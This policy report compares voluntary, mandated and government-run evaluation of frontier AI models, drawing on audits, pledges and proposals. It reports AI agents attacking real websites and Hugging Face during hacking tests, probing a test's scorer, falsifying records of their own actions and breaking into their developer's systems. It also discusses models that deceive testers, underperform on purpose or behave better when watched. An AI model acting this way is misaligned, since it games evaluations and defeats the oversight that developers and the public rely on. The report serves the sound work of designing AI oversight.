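# Outside evaluators or government testers: who should examine advanced AI models, and how the choice shapes the evaluation market

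## What outside evaluators do and how governments can use them

Outside evaluators are organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) models or examine the companies that build them, and are not part of those companies or of a government. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train and release. For years, developers largely decided whether to give outside evaluators access. Governments took a closer interest in 2026, after AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. The heads of leading companies then committed to independent evaluation, and California's governor signed two laws on the subject. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations",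 private bodies that the state recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

A government that wants frontier models checked can leave developers and evaluators to make their own agreements, require developers to give evaluators access, test the models with its own staff, or combine these approaches. In this report, "in-house" testing means testing by a government body's own employees, and "self-assessment" means a developer's testing of its own models.

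### Why a developer's own claims may need checking

A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section using unpublished material and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also overlooked the possibility that a model might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it.

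METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results for the model and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research since its release. METR had found a correct conclusion that rested on inadequate evidence. This matters because the same reasoning, applied to a stronger model, could lead to a wrong conclusion that looked just as convincing. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

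A reader of the public report could hardly have produced METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review also draws on evidence from a previous review, including a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version leaves out, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on developers' assessments of their own models. The first is that developers may fail to foresee how their systems could cause harm, especially where a close-knit team has stopped voicing its doubts. The second is that a company in a hurry to release a model has an interest in finding it safe, and may press its safety staff to sign off early. The paper also argues that more public disclosure would not be enough, since many of the relevant details are properly confidential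 and take an expert to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for granting evaluators access. Some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company shows it to outsiders who then report their conclusions.

There is some evidence that outside checks change what developers do. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, and so have a stake in the demand for such work. Brundage and colleagues also concede the main advantage of self-assessment, which is that insiders see far more. An outside examiner with little access can reach the wrong conclusion even without a conflict of interest.

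### What an evaluation is and what an audit is

An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An audit checks a developer's claims, models or practices against a stated standard and ends in a judgement. Asking a model a thousand chemistry questions and recording its score is an evaluation. Deciding whether the score supports the developer's statement that the model is safe to release is part of an audit.

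The meaning of "audit" varies between papers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing regimes in nine high-risk settings, applies the term to exploratory evaluations as well. Brundage and colleagues are stricter and hold that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

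Stein and colleagues distinguish between audits of a company's governance, its security, and its models. In a governance audit, the auditor mostly reviews documents to check how the company identifies risks, what thresholds it has set for acting on them, who is responsible, and what happens in an emergency. In a security audit, the auditor examines the digital and physical defences that keep unauthorised people away from the company's technology and data. In a model audit, the auditor assesses the system's behaviour and capabilities. Methods include standard question sets, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output, and studies of effects on users.

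A good result on one of these implies little about the others. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model reliably refuses to help with a weapon. That finding offers little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and retrain it to stop refusing. Brundage and colleagues see a central danger in auditors assessing a component correctly but misjudging the company as a whole, so they want auditors to treat the whole organisation as the main unit of analysis. Most assessments have instead concentrated on models.

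Stein and colleagues also divide every audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence, and judging that evidence. Different bodies can do different steps. A public agency could write a test, pay a private firm to run it, and decide for itself whether the result is acceptable.

### Levels of access

What an evaluator can learn about a model depends on how much of it the evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. That is enough to run a benchmark, a standardised test for models. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were about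 50% accurate on average and that the best reached about 67%. The models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

Grey-box access adds some further tools or information, commonly a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A public product typically has filters that block dangerous requests, so a tester who uses it learns whether the filters hold but little about what the model could do if they failed. With an unfiltered version, the tester can tell the model to break into a simulated computer network and see how far it gets. Developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

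White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal workings. The evaluator can then check whether the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, which outputs alone may not reveal. To do this, the evaluator looks for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies the detection, suppresses the pattern, and runs the test again. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier good behavior was weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

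How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. Input and output data may be enough for a researcher checking whether a system produces unlawfully discriminatory results. Commenters told the agency that evaluators may need much more to estimate the damage from malicious use, and one argued for simulating the position of someone who had stolen the model. NTIA also notes that a developer that gives access may lose trade secrets or weaken its controls against misuse, and that personal data may leak.

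At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. The black-to-white scale describes access to the model, but an auditor of a company needs other things too. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic still withheld model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR therefore had less than complete white-box access, which would include the architecture.

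### The organisations

The private organisations differ a good deal in what they do:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and how far they can speed up AI research, and it reviews developers' risk assessments.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is among the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports.
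- Irregular is a security firm that has served as Anthropic's outside partner for tests of hacking ability, some of them on models without the standard filters and monitoring, according to IT Brief New Zealand.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds tools for studying how models behave and what goes on inside them.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of frontier developers should run, and is the home of Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

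Three public bodies matter most for the choice between outside and in-house testing:

- CAISSI, whose full name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, belongs to the US Commerce Department and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's testing body and examines some frontier models before their release.
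- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

CAISSI was called CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, until an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The Department of Commerce is making this change in its communications.

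Public and private evaluators already work together. METR's *Featured Research* page lists a partnership with UK AISI and technical assistance to the EU AI Office, and DualChem came out of a joint project between CAISSI and a private firm. A government that tests models in-house may still buy or borrow many of its methods from outside groups.

### Four questions inside the word "mandate"

People who want governments to "mandate" evaluation can mean quite different things. Lawmakers have at least four decisions to make, and can make each separately.

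A law might require AI developers to be audited every year, before each major release, or only after a serious incident. It might instead leave audits voluntary and set standards for any that companies commission.

A duty to undergo an audit does little if the company decides what the auditor sees. Mandated access is a legal duty to let a qualified outside evaluator examine models or records, and its terms also have to cover what the evaluator may publish. Reuters reports that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers need the company's approval to publish, while METR does not but must accept narrowly defined redactions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk.

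A developer may choose its own examiner, as Anthropic and OpenAI currently do. A public body may instead appoint a private or academic auditor, or send its own staff.

Money for outside evaluations can come from the developer, public funds, donors, or a pool to which many companies contribute. Whoever pays often chooses the evaluator, but not always. For example, METR does risk assessments at Anthropic's invitation and takes no compensation for them, though it accepts model access and usage credits from developers.

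The main policy options answer these questions as follows.

| Option | Must the developer be examined? | Must it grant access? | Who chooses the examiner? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | No | Only as far as it has agreed | The developer, if the evaluator accepts | Developer, donors or the evaluator, by agreement |
| Mandated access for outside evaluators | Usually, at times fixed by law | Yes, to qualified evaluators | Developer or public body, depending on the law | Developer, industry pool or public funds, depending on the law |
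| In-house government testing | Only if a law requires it | Only if a law requires it | Government, which uses its own staff | Public budget, sometimes with industry fees |
| Mixed system | Yes, for the matters the law covers | Yes, possibly to different depths for public and private examiners | Government for some audits, developer or public body for others | Public budget for government work, other sources for the rest |

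Governments can test AI models without forcing developers to take part. In the United States, the government currently runs its own tests under voluntary agreements with developers. Edwards reports that CAISI made such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, providing for tests before and after release, some in classified settings, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. In August the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

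Mandated access leaves the most undecided, including who chooses the evaluator and who can dismiss it. One law could let the developer hire a firm that wants its contract renewed, while another could require the developer to admit an auditor it had never met and could not dismiss.

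## The case for leaving access to voluntary agreement

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer and an evaluator agree on what the evaluator will examine, how long it will have, and what it may publish. The fullest account of how developers think this should work is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. The report describes what member companies do or have considered doing. It does not argue against legislation, but it contains most of the reasons a developer would give for keeping these decisions out of the law.

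### What developers want from outside assessors

The Forum sorts outside assessments by the job they do for the developer: confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. The assessor may also review how the developer designed the tests, asking for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A broader review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, covers the whole argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe.

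Robustness assessments test safety claims with methods the developer did not use. METR, for instance, brings its own tasks, and other assessors attack a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. If people using different methods reach the same answer, it deserves more confidence.

Supplementation means extra help. For example, a developer that lacks biosecurity expertise may ask specialists to design a test without asking them to judge any of its claims. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had worked with outside assessors even if none of them had checked its conclusions. The Forum even allows a company's own staff to do some of the open-ended testing it describes under robustness, provided they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests.

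The access an assessor needs depends on the job. Rerunning a test can require a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. Reviewing an argument mostly requires documents. An assessor with new methods needs more time with the model itself, and perhaps a version with little safety training. The Forum also wants the depth of an assessment to depend on the risk. Some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous capability, while a model near a threshold may also need robustness testing. A law that set one level of access would give some assessors too little and give others confidential information they didn't need.

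This is a good argument against a rigid law but a weaker one against a law that requires access suited to the question being evaluated, though such a law is hard to write. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose a common classification of access to fill the gap, so the problem may be more with how a rule is drafted than with having one at all.

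Secrecy is a second reason for keeping control with the developer. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. Training data and model weights are the obvious things to guard. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also generally withholds its model architecture from METR, because evaluators may work for other companies too and it fears the details could leak.

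The methods are also unsettled. In August 2025 the Forum found no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors designed their studies differently and their results were hard to compare. Few organisations could do the work rigorously and securely. A law that prescribed a method then could have bound evaluators to it even after they found a better one. But a law can require developers to give assessors access without prescribing the assessors' methods.

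Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different kind of reason for voluntary action in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks good practices spread through competition. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz doubts how much this achieves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is proud of, which could give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, in which case copying them would not be enough.

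### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei applied this approach to outside evaluation on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to giving ongoing access, much like an employee's, to a team of "embedded" evaluators who would work inside the company alongside its staff. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend). They would examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic made this promise unilaterally and could break it, though doing so would damage its reputation.

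Anthropic took about five weeks to begin, announcing on 15 October that the six METR staff had moved in. The publication terms are unusually generous. METR may publish without approval and say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Clubic reports that the team does not share its work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

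Only METR has these terms, as the sole evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. The lowest tier, where publication needs approval, includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrow reviews. Infobae also reports that the consultancy Accenture is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and that Anthropic is in early talks with others.

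OpenAI's promise was shorter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", with details to follow, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. About nine weeks later, in November, OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors that partly keep the promise. It is less clear whether all four have employee-like access, and Mowshowitz put "somewhat" in the title of his report on the agreements.

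Between these two announcements came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It is a single page, and Trump himself described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

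- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes what does not.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
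- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The auditor clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits companies to much less than Amodei's pledge does. It sets no level of access and gives the auditor no right to publish. The auditor's question is also narrow. If a company installed a filter meant to catch only half of all dangerous requests, and it did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter was operating as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method either, though the companies agreed to meet and work out standards.

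By December 2026, two of the six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had made agreements with outside evaluators that at least partly implement the accord's third layer. Both had promised to do so before they signed the accord, so it did little to bring these agreements about. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have engaged an external auditor because of the accord.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

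An investigation from the month before the pledges gives a better idea of how voluntary access works under pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

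OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It then invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data as questions came up.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR told OpenAI in a private report that this set was incomplete. In response, OpenAI shared 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, using a simpler rule meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other.

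That was far too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. METR took no fee, as usual, but estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. In effect, OpenAI paid the main running cost of an inquiry into its own agents, which raises a question about independence that a later section discusses. Without OpenAI's help, an evaluator would have needed both the money and permission to run the models at that speed.

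METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked more than to steal the answers. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also did a good deal of research into falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials.

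Some of the gaps in METR's findings were not caused by OpenAI's terms. The transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI had copied the messages after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held them, so METR could not rule out tampering, though it thought it unlikely. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had joined the attack. METR found that the model made errors and described the agents' behaviour too charitably. It did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

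OpenAI also restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned fixes. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have explained some of what happened, but following this up was out of scope too. METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication.

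The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports what METR says a full investigation would involve. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures addressed the cause. This could take weeks or months, though METR accepts that a narrower first investigation could supply basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind. It revealed a great deal about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but much less about why training had produced agents that would do it.

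OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private report, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

This went rather well for a voluntary arrangement. Outsiders were on site within about two and a half weeks of the attack, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and the company gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. A statutory inquiry might have started later. But METR could only ask for the larger set of transcripts. If OpenAI had refused, the investigators would have had to rely on 285 transcripts chosen by the company.

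### Narrowing, delay and withdrawal

The main objection to voluntary access is that the developer can narrow, delay or withdraw it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a concern among researchers and evaluators that leading companies have too much influence over independent reviews, through publication restrictions and control of sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous.

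Companies have narrowed outside reviews in several documented cases. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate. Anthropic decides whether SecureBio may publish. Even METR, which has the best terms of any of Anthropic's evaluators, had to accept heavy redactions to its October assessment. A review can also be narrow without any sign that the company forced this. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind the report, including internal test suites and the staff survey.

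Delay is harder to judge. The investigators received OpenAI's larger set of transcripts on their third visit, more than two weeks after their first. Disorder may explain the delay, since the company was busy with its own investigation and METR praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. Whatever the cause, such a delay would leave an evaluator with a fixed deadline less time to study the transcripts.

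Withdrawal is the hardest of the three to document, because a company that decides not to invite an evaluator back doesn't need to announce it. The possibility of withdrawal can still affect what evaluators write. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The developer in this case had withdrawn nothing, but METR says its investigators were aware that they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions.

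A developer also decides how many people to let in. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and would treat its findings as those of a pilot. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. Bank examiners are also sent by a regulator, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

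Developers have a reasonable reply to part of this. A law, too, would have to protect sensitive information. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's publications and lets METR complain publicly about redactions, so it cannot quietly make heavy cuts to a report. A company that abandoned a public pledge would probably face some consequences.

These safeguards depend on an evaluator who is already inside the company and free to speak, a freedom that METR has at Anthropic but SecureBio does not. The safeguards also do nothing about a company that never invites an evaluator, and Amodei does not claim otherwise. His September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and his November essay proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing.

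## The case for requiring developers to admit outside evaluators

Some supporters of mandated access go further than Amodei and think that even a willing developer has too much control over the people who examine it. They argue that developers hold most of the evidence about their models, and that evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the company because they need its permission to see that evidence. In their view, a legal right of access would remove that reason. They also expect several independent evaluators to find more problems than one would, and to be harder to silence than a single public office.

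### Why permission may not be enough

Few people dispute that developers hold most of the evidence, and Brundage and colleagues expect this to matter more over time. Companies may use some dangerous systems only internally, or offer them only to selected customers. They already withhold some details of how someone might use their models to make weapons, because criminals could use the information. As systems become more complex, their final answers will reveal less about how they work, and more capable models may deceive testers or do badly on purpose. The Hugging Face attack shows why internal systems matter. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and nobody could have learned how it behaved by testing OpenAI's public products.

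Industry also has most of the computing power and the experts. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She adds that evaluators without a relationship with a developer often cannot get full access to models and training data.

Negotiations in October 2026 show how much a developer's permission can depend on the terms it sets. Anthropic and OpenAI had said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. Yet on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. Anthropic says this account does not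 fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's two new laws on evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say of developers, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Some evaluators can be blunter because they depend less on that access. In the discussion of the forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research says that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence.

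A legal right of access would help the evaluators who do depend on developers. An evaluator that knows it can return next year whatever it writes risks much less by publishing a harsh report. A voluntary code cannot guarantee this access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own independence, cannot stop developers from using future access to influence present findings.

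But a law could fail to stop this too if it let developers freely choose or replace their examiners. A company that disliked one evaluator's report could then hire a friendlier one and still obey the law.

Several evaluators would plausibly find more problems than one would, though this claim rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Few organisations know both biological weapons and computer security well. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several developers can also notice when a problem at one company resembles a problem at another.

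There is better evidence that a government can shut out a public examiner or hide its work. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving UK AISI early access to their models until 11 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The administration also kept its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Private evaluators could report problems that a public office was unwilling or unable to disclose, but having more of them would add little protection if they had all signed the same restrictive agreement with the developer.

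### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, gives the most developed account of what these evaluators should do. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors must base both on deep, secure access to non-public information, so even a careful test of a public chatbot does not meet the definition.

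The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that emerge as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. The framework deals mainly with companies that keep their model weights private, because anyone can download and examine a model whose weights are public.

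Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can draw conclusions mainly about that system, on the assumption that the company's information is accurate.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. This supports conclusions about how the company as a whole manages risk.
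- At AAL-3, the auditor checks more claims directly and looks at the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The conclusions need fewer assumptions, but the auditor still cannot rule out serious deception.
- At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to withstand deception. The auditor can conclude that the company has not misled them about anything significant.

Suppose a company claims that its filters stop a model from helping people make chemical weapons. An AAL-1 auditor might attack the filters on the version the company supplies. An AAL-2 auditor might also check company records to see whether some customers get a version without filters. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be confident that the company was not hiding another version.

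Brundage and colleagues would start all frontier developers at AAL-1 and soon move the most advanced ones up to AAL-2. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. A law can therefore require a developer to open its records, but no auditor can yet certify that the developer is hiding nothing. Even a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, so they recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

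### What older industries suggest

AI evaluation in January 2026 compared poorly with similar work in older industries. Evaluators usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts and assessed a model at a single point in time, though the company might soon change it. Even their most rigorous work took a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. Financial auditors, by contrast, routinely examine highly sensitive records under common professional rules and test a company's internal controls as well as its figures. Aviation requires incident reporting and approval of designs before use. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, search creatively for weaknesses and then help to fix them.

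These industries also provide warnings. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of letting a manufacturer do too much of its own certification. Enron and Wirecard collapsed despite having financial auditors, so a requirement to hire an auditor is not enough. Brundage and colleagues blame failures of this kind on auditors' dependence on a few large clients.

The history also doesn't show that a law is always necessary. Companies choose to pay Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify their consumer products because buyers may avoid uncertified goods. By contrast, the United States made approval before sale compulsory for drugs, but only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

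The best reason to legally require AI developers to admit outside evaluators is probably that audits take money and time. A responsible developer that accepts them takes on a burden that a careless rival avoids, while the public remains exposed to the rival's mistakes. This argument would hold even if every evaluator were fearless. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for every frontier developer to take part but leaves open how to achieve this, with pressure from customers and insurers among the options. AVERI, Brundage's organisation, later endorsed an Illinois law that requires audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

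The paper proposes that private auditors do most of the auditing because governments struggle to recruit and retain enough experts and to keep up with new models. The proposal is also meant to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Governments would still set minimum standards for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work.

### Leicht's shortcut

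In September 2026, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposed that the White House tell developers to admit outside evaluators without waiting for a law. He would have preferred a law, possibly based on the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected developers to comply because Anthropic and OpenAI were unlikely to want to sue the government while preparing to sell shares to the public.

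The evaluators would investigate incidents and report to the government on what happened and what should change. Between incidents, a few of them would work inside each company, reading its internal messages and logs and questioning executives. Leicht wants them to oversee the company as well as its models because it may make a dangerous decision, such as how to set up a training run, long before a release. The evaluators could alert officials to a problem but not order the company to fix it.

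He gives four reasons for not sending government staff. The government does not have enough qualified people. Several departments are competing for control of AI policy, so expertise built up in one may go to waste if another wins. Outside evaluators already know the developers' safety teams, and he thinks those teams would stop talking freely if someone from the National Security Agency joined their chat channel. He also considers it too intrusive for officials to sit inside private companies, and compares this to what the Chinese Communist Party does.

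These are good reasons to use outside evaluators in an emergency, but the plan gives them no legal right of access. Evaluators would depend less on the developer and more on the White House, which could lose interest or use them selectively. Leicht concedes that this trades one objectionable concentration of power for another. His plan also seems to separate evaluators only weakly from the government, since they would have little authority to do anything it had not asked for.

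Leicht recognises that evaluators who get on well with a company may go easy on it. He thinks a government mandate would let them be more adversarial, because the company could no longer refuse to be evaluated. That may be right, but a more adversarial evaluator might lose the rapport that was one of his reasons for preferring outsiders. He also suggests rotating evaluators and having the government oversee them, which would still require the government to have some expertise of its own.

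### The researchers' letter

The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms evaluators would need. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it six days after Amodei's pledge. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. A company could redact a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Evaluators could also take their concerns directly to the company's board.

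The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments inside the company. Evaluators would use the same relevant systems, data and tools, work in the same spaces, and talk to staff one to one. The stated exceptions cover sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model architecture from METR would therefore fall short of this standard if the company's own risk assessors can see it. Equal access is less useful, however, if a company withholds information from its own safety staff, because evaluators wouldn't get that information either.

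The signatories also want each company to admit several outside organisations, which would be free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. They ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

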